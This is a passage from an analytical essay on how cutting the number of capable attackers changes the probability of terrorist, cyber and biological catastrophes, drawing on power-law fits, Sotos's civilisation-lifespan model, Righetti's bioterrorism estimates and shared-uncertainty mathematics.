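That calculation treats the exponent of 1.4 as exact. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the data, refitted the curve to each, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, under which very large attacks eventually become rarer than a power law predicts. The last column below uses their per-attack chances in 1−e^(−mq), with a tenth as many attacks.

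| Curve | Chance per deadly attack (q) | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | With a tenth as many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, from ten deaths up | 0.0027% | 30% | 20–41% | 3.5% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 0.0035% | 35% | 18–67% | 4.5% |
| Stretched exponential | 0.0016% | 19% | 12–27% | 2.1% |
| Log-normal | 0.0009% | 11% | 6–17% | 1.2% |

With a tenth as many attacks, there would still have been more than 1,300 deadly ones over the 40 years. At least one deadly attack would still have been certain, but the chance of an attack as large as the one in 2001 would have fallen from 11–35% to about 1–5%.

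With fewer attacks, the largest expected attack would also have been smaller. Under the simple power law, an attack that kills about 1,400 people or more happens once in 40 years on average. With a tenth as many attacks, that threshold falls to about 270 deaths. It falls only about fivefold because the death toll of the largest expected attack grows more slowly than the number of attacks.

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 show the same levelling off in probability as attacks become more frequent. With 10,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law gave a 94% chance of at least one attack as large as September 11, compared with 46% for 2,000 a year and 12% for 400. Cutting attacks from 10,000 to 2,000 a year therefore roughly halves the chance, while cutting them from 2,000 to 400 divides it by almost four. The two other distributions gave lower chances in all three scenarios,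 down to 4% with 400 attacks a year.

The study also estimated the chance of an attack of that size during the 40 years by type of weapon. The chance was highest for explosives, at 37%, and only 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons together, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. Attacks with chemical and biological weapons can be very large, but they were so rare at every size that mq was small. The 2.3% estimate is therefore a poor guide to a future in which many more people could carry out such attacks.

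### Objections to the extrapolation

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the study with six commentaries, including White's and Mohler's. Several of the commentators question whether a curve fitted mostly to attacks with dozens of deaths is reliable for attacks with nearly 3,000.

Reich and Porter (2013) used a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case. Fitted to attacks with more than ten deaths, it gave an 8.9% chance of an attack the size of the one in 2001. The chance fell to 1% with a threshold of 50 deaths and to almost zero with a threshold of 100. They compared the problem to predicting extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where most storms are thunderstorms but the worst rain usually comes from tropical storms, so data about thunderstorms may be of little use for predicting it.

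Reich and Porter's higher thresholds leave few attacks to estimate from. Only 33 attacks in the data killed more than 100 people, and an estimate from so few is very uncertain. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power-law results depend much less on the threshold, and they do not call the original analysis inappropriate.

Mohler found a similar problem in the data on explosives. The power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings badly, and when he allowed the curve to change at 80 deaths, the chance of an attack the size of the one in 2001 fell from 37% to about 4%. The statistical evidence for the change was modest (p = 0.07). He also asks whether every kind of weapon could kill as many people as the power law allows. The power law implies a 5% chance that the largest attack in the sample kills more than about 12,000 people, which is hard to imagine with knives or firearms. Schoenberg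 (2013) suggests trying a tapered Pareto distribution, whose tail eventually falls off faster, which might make the 2001 attack an outlier after all.

The uncertainty ranges may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained that probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

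Other commentators doubt that past attacks are a good guide to future ones. Gill (2013) notes that home-grown terrorism declined sharply in Western Europe during the period, while Eastern Europe, which had hardly any before the Soviet Union collapsed, later saw regular attacks. White notes that a forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from the previous 40 years would have expected assassins to kill five American presidents in the twentieth century, but they killed only one.

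Gill also questions whether deaths are the right measure of severity, since terrorists aim to spread fear. When two men killed a soldier in London in May 2013, the murder received far more attention in Western countries than a series of attacks that had killed 449 people in Iraq a week earlier. An attack can therefore have catastrophic political effects even if it kills few people, so q depends on which harm one is trying to prevent.

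In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) agreed with the commentators that accurate estimates are difficult. Most of the commentators' objections about the shape of the curve imply that q is smaller than Clauset and Woodard estimated. A smaller q would make the original danger smaller, but a tenfold cut in attacks would then remove a slightly larger share of it.

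The mq calculation has a bigger problem if the largest attacks have different causes from the rest. Mohler points out that the 2001 attack took a high degree of planning and coordination. If only a few well-organised groups can carry out such an attack, stopping nine tenths of ordinary attackers might hardly reduce the danger.

### When the largest attacks do most of the harm

The average harm per attack, h, depends heavily on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. In the simple power law for terrorism, attacks ten times as deadly are 25 times rarer, so the largest attacks contribute less to the average than the more common smaller ones. If attacks ten times as harmful were less than ten times rarer, the largest attacks would contribute more, and the average would be infinite unless harm had an upper limit.

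Henderson and colleagues found that pattern in cyber incidents. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found over 150 events with more than one victim. Four were catastrophes that cost about $1 billion or more. One of these, the CrowdStrike outage, came from a faulty software update, so the data include accidents as well as attacks. The team measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. Events ten times as large were only about 5.5 times rarer.

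They extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, a 2023 data breach and the largest event in the sample, would happen about once every 206 years and cost around $200 billion. The sample had about 30 multi-victim events a year, so at least one is practically certain in any year, while the chance of a $200 billion one is roughly 0.5%. The 206-year estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The team chose the power law because they wanted a worst case, but two curves with thinner tails fitted the data slightly, though not significantly, better.

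If the power law is right, the average size of an event is infinite unless something caps it. A cap must exist because the world has a finite number of organisations to attack. Expected harm then depends mainly on how high the cap is. If the cap stays fixed, cutting the number of events tenfold still removes nine tenths of the additive harm.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies a similar extrapolation to chemical and biological terrorism, where attacks ten times as deadly are only about three times rarer. It assumes one attack a year and calculates a 0.0014% chance that an attack kills more than five billion people. If one in ten attacks of that size leads to human extinction, as the paper assumes, the yearly chance of extinction is about one in 700,000. The extrapolation, which the paper calls "naive", extends a pattern from much smaller attacks across more than nine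 orders of magnitude. But it shows how the chance of extinction can be far from levelling off even when attacks are common. A tenth as many attacks would lower that chance to about one in seven million a year.

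## How does the length of time considered change the answer?

A one-in-seven-million chance of extinction each year adds up to about 76% over ten million years. Whether a probability has levelled off therefore depends partly on how many years it covers.

The hazard rate, r, is the expected number of successful attacks per year, which equals the number of actors times each actor's yearly chance of success. Over T years the expected number of successes, m, is rT, so the overall probability of at least one success is 1−e^(−rT). If r is constant and above zero, this probability gets close to 1 when T is long enough.

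A tenfold cut in the number of actors divides r by ten, so it changes the probability exactly as much as making the period ten times shorter. Righetti calculates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. That would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. If the yearly chance stayed at 1.0%, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 9.6% over a decade, 63% over a century and 99.996% over a thousand years. With a tenth as many actors, those figures would be 1.0%, 9.6% and 63%. The cut therefore removes about nine tenths of the risk over a decade, but only a little more than a third over a thousand years.

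### The average wait

If successful attacks occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−rt). Summing this chance over all future time gives an average wait of 1/r years for the first successful attack. Cutting the number of actors tenfold cuts r tenfold, so the average wait becomes ten times longer, even if the overall probability of a successful attack remains close to 100%.

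If attacks succeed once a year on average, the chance of at least one success within ten years is 99.995%, and the average wait for the first is one year. Cutting that rate tenfold lowers the ten-year chance to 63% and raises the average wait to ten years. Over a century, the same cut hardly changes the chance of a successful attack, from about 100% to 99.995%, but it still delays the first one by nine years on average.

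The wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. If the average is ten years, there is a 9.5% chance of a successful attack in the first year and a 37% chance of none in the first ten. The median wait is about 0.7/r, or seven years, so the first successful attack is as likely as not to happen by then. If the hazard rate is constant, the remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the world has already gone without a successful attack. After ten years without one, the average wait is still another ten years.

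The probability of a catastrophe can also become intolerable long before the median time to one. In an unfinished 2018 draft, Shovelain and Turchin give the example of 100 groups that each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The overall probability takes about 3,000 years to reach 95%, but only about 100 years to reach 10%, which they consider unacceptable. If there were a tenth as many groups, both times would be ten times longer.

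### What a longer wait is worth

A wait ten times as long for the first successful attack may still be short, and extra years in the distant future may not count for much. One way to compare waits is to suppose that a civilisation produces a steady benefit of 1 per year until that attack ends it, and to discount future benefits at a rate d. At d = 3%, a benefit a year from now counts for about 3% less than the same benefit today.

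A benefit t years from now has a discounted value of e^(−dt), and the chance that the civilisation still exists then is e^(−rt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(d+r)t), which adds up to 1/(d+r) over all future time. The table uses a discount rate of 3%, at which a benefit of 1 a year that was certain to last for ever would be worth 33.3.

| Successes per year before the cut (r) | Average wait before | Average wait after a tenfold cut | Value before | Value after |
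|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 1,000 years | 25.0 | 32.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 100 years | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 0.97 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At one success a year, the cut makes the future about eight times as valuable, though the chance of an attack within a century stays close to 100%. At 100 successes a year, the cut multiplies the value by ten but adds only about a month of benefit. The cut adds the most value when r is √10 times the discount rate, or about 9.5% a year here, which raises the value from 8.0 to 25.3.

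The top row depends most on the discount rate. There, the tenfold cut adds 9,000 years to the average wait but less than one year's worth of discounted benefit, because nearly all the extra years are too far away to count for much at 3%. Without discounting, the value equals the average wait, which a tenfold cut always multiplies by ten.

These figures apply to terminal harm. If each attack instead does harm h and life continues, the discounted harm is rh/d. Cutting the hazard rate tenfold then reduces that harm by 90%, whatever the initial rate.

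### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

Sotos built his model to estimate L, the average lifespan of a civilisation that can send signals into space. L is a factor in Drake's equation, which estimates how many such civilisations the galaxy contains by multiplying L by other quantities, such as the rate at which stars form.

In the model, each of E entities has a chance P per year of ending civilisation, so E and P correspond to N and p. Civilisation survives y years with probability (1−P)^(Ey). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of ln(0.5)/(E ln(1−P)), or about 0.7/(EP) years. The mean is 1/(EP), which Sotos treats as an upper limit on L.

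Sotos set E at roughly 180,000, the number of people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques. If P is one in ten million, EP is 0.018 and the median is about 39 years. If P is one in a billion, the median is about 3,900 years. Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, but this holds only if P is above about one in 260 million.

With P at one in ten million, civilisation has an 83% chance of ending within a century. A tenfold cut in E would lower that to 16%, so even in this bleak version of the model, an imperfect control could greatly reduce the risk. Over a thousand years, the same cut would lower the chance only from almost 100% to 83%.

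A few years earlier, the mathematician Cooper (2013) similarly argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that any species advanced enough for space travel will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. According to Sotos, Cooper assumed a population of ten billion in which each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of launching a civilisation-ending attack, which implies 1,000 such attacks in the first year.

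With 1,000 expected successes a year, the average wait is about nine hours. A tenfold cut extends it to less than four days, and an average wait of a century requires a cut by a factor of 100,000. These figures treat all ten billion people as capable of the attack. Replacing them with Sotos's 180,000, while keeping the same yearly chance, lengthens the average wait from nine hours to 56 years. Who counts as capable therefore determines whether a tenfold cut is useless or could save civilisation for several generations.

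### Does the silence of the universe support a high hazard rate?

Both models offer an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens even though the galaxy is old enough for one species to have visited every habitable world many times. In Sotos's model, the number of surviving civilisations halves with each median lifespan, so only one in 10^24 is left after 80 median lifespans. He compares this to Hanson's "Great Filter", which is whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that spread across space.

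If the median is 39 years, 80 medians take about 3,100 years. A tenfold cut in E lengthens that to 31,000 years, which is still far too short to settle a galaxy. But the cut could greatly help a civilisation that only had to survive for a limited time. If it would be safe after 500 years, perhaps because it had spread to other planets, its chance of lasting that long would rise from about 0.01% to 41%.

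*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that self-destruction isn't needed to explain why we see no other civilisations. When the calculation properly includes scientific uncertainty, it isn't at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. The paper therefore calls pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox unfounded. It also points out that self-destruction could explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation destroyed itself, since even if 99% did, plenty would be left for us to see. Sotos's model produces that result by assuming that the hazard rate stays constant for thousands of years in every civilisation, and that assumption needs evidence.

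### Authors, attempts and failures

Sotos's count of authors may include people who could not make a plague, and it leaves out capable people who publish nothing, such as technicians or scientists in secret weapons programmes. The median is inversely proportional to E, so a tenfold error in E changes the median tenfold. Righetti used a completely different method and estimated that 89,000 people are capable, about half of Sotos's figure. But he counted people who could carry out an attack with a known virus, and presumably far fewer could design one that ends civilisation.

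The assumption in Sotos's model that every attack succeeds matters more. Sotos describes P as a measure of a civilisation's psychology and social conditions, while E covers what its technology can do, so P is the chance that an entity decides to attack. One in ten million a year is a reasonable guess for how often capable people try, since it lies between Righetti's rates for people with doctorates and people with bachelor's degrees. But in Righetti's model, only about one attack in five causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, which would still be very far from the end of civilisation.

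If a share s of attacks succeeds, the median becomes 0.7/(EPs). Nobody knows s for an attack meant to end civilisation. Suppose one attack in five causes an epidemic of the size Righetti considers, and one such epidemic in 1,000 ends civilisation. Then s is one in 5,000, and the median rises from 39 years to about 190,000. The one in 1,000 is an invented number, but leaving s out of the model assumes that every attack succeeds, which is much harder to believe.

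### If the danger passes

The overall probability saturates over a long enough period only if r doesn't fall towards zero. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) notes that even a small chance of a self-annihilating war makes destruction more likely the longer a civilisation lasts. The paper also describes a "stabilization" solution to the Fermi paradox, in which a long-lived civilisation must have learned to protect itself from every threat, including those it creates.

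Suppose the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and halves every 20 years as protection improves. The expected number of successful attacks over all future time is 0.05 × 20/ln 2, or about 1.44, so the chance that an attack ever succeeds is 76%. Cutting the number of actors tenfold lowers the expected number to 0.144 and the chance to 13%. This reduction is permanent, whereas with a constant hazard rate the same cut would only delay the first success.

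So when judging a control, T should be roughly as long as the danger lasts. A long dangerous period can put the world near saturation even if the yearly risk is modest, but if the danger will probably pass within decades, there is no reason to add up the risk over thousands of years.

### If the number of capable actors grows

The hazard rate could also rise as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. If r starts at r₀ and grows exponentially at rate g, the expected number of successes by year T is r₀(e^(gT)−1)/g. Setting this to ln 2 gives a median wait of ln(1+gM)/g, where M is the median with no growth.

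Sotos found that a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190 if the number of entities, E, grows by 1% a year. The formula above gives 195. Growth that slow hardly matters over a decade, but it doubles E about every 70 years and multiplies it by seven over two centuries.

Shovelain and Turchin object that even Sotos's main calculation assumes a constant number of entities, though technological civilisations tend to change quickly. They assume that the number of dangerous actors doubles every two years, by analogy with the falling cost of computing. In their example, starting with one actor and a yearly chance of one in 100,000, the probability of a catastrophe rises from 1.4% after ten years to 98.7% after twenty. They conclude that most of the danger will fall within a single "dangerous decade", which could start in the 2020s.

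The arithmetic exaggerates how sudden the change would be. The formula multiplies the current number of actors by the whole time elapsed, which treats people who have only just become capable as if they had been capable from the start. It also doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years instead of every two. With both errors corrected, the same rise in probability takes about 16 years. The broader conclusion still holds, because the probability goes from negligible to nearly certain in about eight doublings.

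Shovelain and Turchin also consider what happens if each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe grows along with the number of actors. If both doubled every two years, the hazard rate would double every year. But neither can double forever, since a probability can't exceed 1 and the world has a limited number of people. They also think a smaller catastrophe might come first and stop the technological progress that produces more dangerous actors.

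### How long a tenfold cut lasts

If the number of capable actors is cut tenfold but keeps growing, it returns to its old level after log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That takes 6.6 years if the number doubles every two years, and 33 years if it doubles every ten.

A control that continues to stop nine in ten would-be capable actors still helps after that, since there would otherwise be ten times as many. But it now lengthens the median wait by at most 3.3 doubling times, rather than making it ten times longer, as the table shows for Sotos's example of a 600-year median.

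| Growth in the number of actors | Median wait before the cut | Median wait after a tenfold cut | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 years | 6,000 years | 5,400 |
| 1% a year | 195 years | 413 years | 218 |
| Doubles every ten years | 54 years | 87 years | 33 |
| Doubles every two years | 15 years | 22 years | 6.6 |

Falling prices could undo a cut in the number of capable attackers even faster than the doubling of computing power suggests. Shovelain and Turchin estimate from the distribution of wealth in the United States that halving the price of a tool triples the number of people who can afford it. At that rate, the number of buyers would grow tenfold if the price fell to about a quarter of its old level. Their estimate comes from research on the very rich, so it is most relevant to equipment that only the very rich can afford. Cheaper equipment also doesn't help a buyer who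 lacks the skill to use it.

When the number of actors is growing quickly, slowing the growth can be as valuable as a large one-time cut. If the number doubles every ten years, a tenfold cut extends the median wait from 54 years to 87. Leaving the initial number unchanged but lengthening the doubling time to 20 years extends the wait to 89.

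## What if actors differ, or their chances rise and fall together?

The formula 1−(1−p)^N assumes that all actors have the same chance of success and that their chances are independent. Neither is true of real attackers. A trained virologist is much more likely to make a virus than an amateur, and a newly discovered flaw in popular software helps every hacker at once. Differences between actors affect which ones a safeguard needs to stop. Factors that help or hinder everyone together can make the chance of an attack level off at, say, 10% or 40% as the number of actors grows, instead of near 100%.

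### When some actors are far more dangerous than others

If each actor i succeeds with probability p_i, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their chances of failure. The chance of at least one success is then 1−∏(1−p_i), where ∏ means "multiply over all the actors". The expected number of successes, m, is now the sum of the p_i. If every p_i is small, the chance of at least one success is close to 1−e^(−m), so the number of actors affects it only through m.

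*The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews the mathematics of trials with unequal chances. The exponential approximation works well if the sum of the p_i² is much smaller than the sum of the p_i. It is less accurate when a few actors have large chances of success.

Suppose 10 strong actors each have a 20% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, and 990 weak ones each have a 0.1% chance.

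| Who is left | Expected successes (m) | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actors | 2.99 | 96% |
| 10 strong and 90 weak (the 900 weakest removed) | 2.09 | 90% |
| 990 weak (the 10 strongest removed) | 0.99 | 63% |
| 1 strong and 99 weak (a representative tenth) | 0.30 | 28% |

Two of these controls leave exactly 100 actors, but one lowers the overall probability by 6 percentage points and the other by 68. Removing the ten strongest actors lowers it much more than removing the 900 weakest. Removing one strong actor divides the chance of no attack by 0.8, as does removing 223 weak ones.

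A control that stopped people at random would leave one strong actor on average, but about a third of the time it would leave none, and the chance of an attack would then be under 10%. If it left three, the chance would be 54%.

Righetti's estimates suggest that the danger of an engineered virus is similarly uneven across actors. Righetti estimates that about 22,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 100,000 with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 49,000 others could carry out such an attack. The estimated yearly chance of an attack is 0.35% from the doctorate holders, 0.1% from the bachelor's graduates, and 0.05% from the others. The doctorate holders are about an eighth of the capable people but account for 70% of the danger, so a control that stopped everyone else would remove only 30% of it.

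These group figures do not add up to Righetti's overall estimates of 89,000 capable people and a 1% yearly chance of an attack, so they are more useful for comparing groups than for totals. The comparison is also uncertain, because it depends on his judgement that doctorate holders are ten times as likely to try as science and engineering graduates, and his range for the yearly chance of an attack by doctorate holders is 0.02% to 6%.

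The same unevenness appears when AI adds new actors. In Righetti's scenario where AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that rarely attempt attacks. The increase would be smaller still without the assumption that easier attacks would tempt people without doctorates to try twice as often.

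The sum of the p_i can also rise while the number of actors stays the same. GovAI's study of computer worms considers a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) as good as those of elite hackers. When respondents assumed this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled.

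### A doubt that applies to everyone

Shared uncertainty is doubt about a fact that raises or lowers every actor's chance, p, together, such as whether a method of attack works at all. With shared uncertainty, the overall probability is 1−E[(1−p)^N], where E is the average over the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each value is.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method works. If it does, each actor who uses it has a 10% chance of success, and if it doesn't, nobody can succeed. So each actor's overall chance is 1%. The table compares this case with one where each actor has an independent 1% chance.

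| Actors (N) | Independent 1% chances | 10% chance that the method works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% |

When the doubt is shared, the curve levels off at 10%, the chance that the method works. If it does work, at least one of 100 actors will almost certainly succeed, so another 900 add almost nothing. The curve can level off at any probability, so a low overall probability doesn't show that reducing the number of actors would help. An overall probability of 10% could come from about ten independent actors with a 1% chance each, in which case a tenfold cut would lower it to about 1%. It could also come from 1,000 actors who depend on the same doubtful method, in which case a tenfold cut would barely change it.

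The same ambiguity exists near the top of the scale. A 99% chance of a catastrophic attack could mean that the actors' chances are independent and known, and that there is a 1% chance they all happen to fail. Cutting the number of actors tenfold would then lower the probability to 37%, by the tenth-root rule. It could also mean that there is a 99% chance that a method works, and that 1,000 actors would each have a 10% chance of success with it. The same cut would then leave the probability at 99%, because if the method works, at least one of the remaining 100 actors would almost certainly succeed. When an expert says "99%", it is therefore worth asking whether the other 1% is the chance that every actor happens to fail or the chance that the method doesn't work.

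Biological attacks that use known virus designs share an uncertainty about whether any of those designs could cause an epidemic. If none could, all of these attacks will fail. Righetti puts the chance that at least one could at 40%. He multiplies this by a 50% chance that the attacker picks a design that could and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounds the product to a one in five chance that an attack causes an epidemic. When the survey behind his report asked whether a design that could cause an epidemic exists, the answers fell into two clusters, as one would expect if respondents disagreed about a fact rather than about an attacker's luck.

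If the other two steps are independent for each attack, the chance of at least one epidemic is 16% after one attack, 37% after five, and 40% after 50. If each attack instead had an independent 16% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one would be 58% after five attacks and 99.98% after 50. Reducing the number of attacks from 50 to five therefore lowers the chance by 3 percentage points if the doubt is shared across attacks, and by 42 if it is not.

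But Righetti expects only about one attack a century. At that rate, the plateau doesn't matter, and cutting the number of attackers tenfold still removes about nine tenths of the risk. The 40% could also change. A new discovery might raise the plateau by giving every attacker a design that works.

### When the doubt concerns the size of p

Experts may agree that an attack is possible but have little idea how likely each actor is to succeed. Suppose this probability, p, lies between one in a million and one in ten, and is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold ranges between them.

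| Actors (N) | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

In the middle of the range, each tenfold cut in m lowers the chance of a catastrophic attack by about 20 percentage points. This is because, for any one value of p, a tenfold cut makes a large difference only if m starts within roughly a factor of ten of 1/p, and there is a one in five chance that it does. If the uncertainty in p covered ten powers of ten, each tenfold cut would lower the chance of an attack by about 10 points. Bostrom's estimate that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would remove 5% or 10% of the risk rests on similar reasoning about the number of attackers needed.

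With only the middle value of p, about one in 3,200, cutting the number of actors from 10,000 to 1,000 appears to lower the probability from 96% to 27%, and cutting it from a million to 100,000 appears to make almost no difference. Including the shared uncertainty about p shrinks the first reduction to 20 percentage points and raises the second to 14.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives an example of this, with stars in place of actors. The chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 inhabited ones, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^(−44). When the calculation instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 inhabited stars, but it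 comes mostly from draws where several factors are high.

With a single average value for each factor in the formula, life somewhere in the galaxy would remain practically certain after a tenfold cut in the number of stars. With the full ranges, the same cut lowers the chance of life from 79% to 55%. Someone who used only the averages would wrongly conclude that the cut makes almost no difference.

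For human attackers, some of the six experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. The typical reviewer's range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable actors, 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. It is hard to judge how wide these ranges should be, since *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* found that security experts differ greatly in how confident they are about their own uncertainty.

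### Waves of attempts

Some shared influences are temporary. Righetti notes that terrorism tends to come in waves, and that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. He also suggests that heavy media coverage of a dangerous new virus might prompt several people to attempt attacks at once.

Suppose we expect an average of ten successful attacks per decade. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of at least one success in any given year is 63%. If the risk is concentrated in a single year and nobody knows which, the chance for any given year is only 10%, and a tenfold cut in the number of actors lowers it to 6.3%. Over the whole decade, the chance of at least one success is 99.995% either way, and the same cut lowers it to 63%.

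If the uncertainty is instead about a permanent fact, such as a 10% chance that a method of attack works at all, the chance of a success stays at 10% however many years of attempts go by. So a yearly probability that has levelled off at 10% could mean either that a disaster is almost certain within a few decades or that it will probably never happen.

### The beta-distribution version

Readers who don't need the mathematics can skip to the next heading.

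The beta distribution is convenient for describing uncertainty about p because it covers values from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a+b). If all actors share one p drawn from this distribution, the chance that none of them succeeds is B(a, b+N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. When a is 1, this simplifies to b/(b+N). The table shows two cases where p averages 1%.

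| Actors (N) | a = 1, b = 99 | a = 0.1, b = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

When N is well above b, the chance of no attack is roughly proportional to N^(−a). Cutting the number of actors tenfold then multiplies that chance by about 10^a, instead of taking its tenth root. The factor is 10 when a is 1, but only 1.26 when a is 0.1. With a = 1, a cut from 10,000 actors to 1,000 lowers the overall probability of an attack from 99% to 91%, so this case falls between the two 99% worlds described earlier.

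The correlation between any two actors' results is 1/(a+b+1), which is about 1% when a is 1 and b is 99. Even a correlation this weak lowers the overall probability for 1,000 actors from 99.996% to 91%. The correlation is 9% both when a is 0.1 and b is 9.9 and in the example of the method that has a 10% chance of working. But with 1,000 actors, the overall probability is 37% in the first case and 10% in the second. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine where the curve levels off.

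A similar result holds when the attack rate is constant but unknown. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes it in a discussion of why people and animals value delayed rewards less, and credits it to Sozou. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1+kt), compared with e^(−kt) if the rate is known to be k. With an average rate of 10% a year, the chance of at least one successful attack in a century is 91% instead of 99.995%, and a tenfold cut in actors lowers the 91% to 50%.

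When the rate is unknown, years without a successful attack also lower the estimate. Here, ten such years would halve it, from 10% a year to 5%.

### Does spread always make survival less likely?

Sotos gave every entity in his model the same yearly chance, P, of ending civilisation. He says any spread around the mean of P would make survival less likely, "because of the positive exponent" in his formula, which would make his short lifespans the longest possible for a civilisation with that mean. Whether he is right depends on what the spread represents, as an example with two actors whose chances average 10% shows.

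| Chances of the two actors | Chance that neither succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% for one and 0% for the other | 80% |
| 10% each | 81% |
| 20% or 0%, decided separately for each | 81% |
| Both 20% or both 0%, with equal probability | 82% |

Sotos's remark is correct for known differences between actors. For a fixed average, the product of the chances of failure is largest when they are all equal. Tang and Tang describe a more general theorem, in which Hoeffding showed that equal chances also spread the total number of successes as widely as possible, making both zero successes and very many successes more likely.

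Sotos illustrates the remark with an entity that acquires the technology specifically to end civilisation. Its P is 1, which makes everyone else's chance irrelevant. Without such an extreme case, known differences between actors have little effect. In the example of 10 strong and 990 weak actors, giving all 1,000 the average chance lowers the overall probability only from 96% to 95%.

The remark is wrong for shared uncertainty. Because of the same exponent that Sotos cites, the chance of survival falls steeply as P rises from zero and then flattens out. Averaging the chance of survival over high and low values of P therefore gives a higher figure than calculating it from the average P.

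The chance of survival can depend greatly on whether P varies between entities or is high or low for all of them together. With 180,000 entities and a mean P of one in ten million, civilisation has a 17% chance of surviving a century. If a tenth of the entities have a P of one in a million and the rest have a P of zero, the chance is still 17%. But if there is a one in ten chance that P is one in a million for every entity, and a nine in ten chance that it is zero for all of them, the chance of survival is 90%.

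Sotos makes his remark while discussing models that assign probability distributions to P and to the number of entities. His results are not the best case when the distribution describes uncertainty about a single P that all entities share. For example, allowing for the possibility that biotechnology cannot end civilisation at all would lengthen the lifespans he calculates.

### Barriers that fail for everyone at once

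A defence that every attacker has to get past can have the same effect as a shared doubt. If it fails for everyone with probability f and otherwise stops every attack, the overall probability is f × (1−(1−p)^N), where p is each attacker's chance of success once the defence has failed. If f is 5%, the overall probability cannot exceed 5%, however many attackers there are.

This cap holds only if the barrier stops every attack when it works. If it still lets through one in 1,000 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the overall probability again rises with the number of attackers. It is 5.9%, close to the cap, when ten attacks would be expected to succeed without the barrier, and 65% when 1,000 would.

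Perfect barriers seem to be rare in biosecurity. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step currently blocks every attempt at an epidemic attack. They compared the defences to Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but several layers together stop most attempts. The number of attackers still matters with defences like these, because each attacker has some chance of getting through.

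Engineers have long studied common-cause failures, which strike several parts of a system at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the usual measure, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. It is unrelated to the beta distribution. The beta-factor model is still the default in IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

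The beta factor shows why adding similar layers of defence may not reduce f by much. Suppose each of three layers fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a million. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, all three fail at least one time in 1,000.

The chance of a successful attack then depends on whether the common cause affects each attempt separately or all attempts at once. If each attempt has its own one in 1,000 chance of defeating all three layers, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 63%. If there is instead a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that lets everyone in, the chance that any of the 1,000 attempts gets through is below 0.2%. Lohn's formula for attempts that must defeat several layers assumes independence both between layers and between attempts, so it covers neither case.

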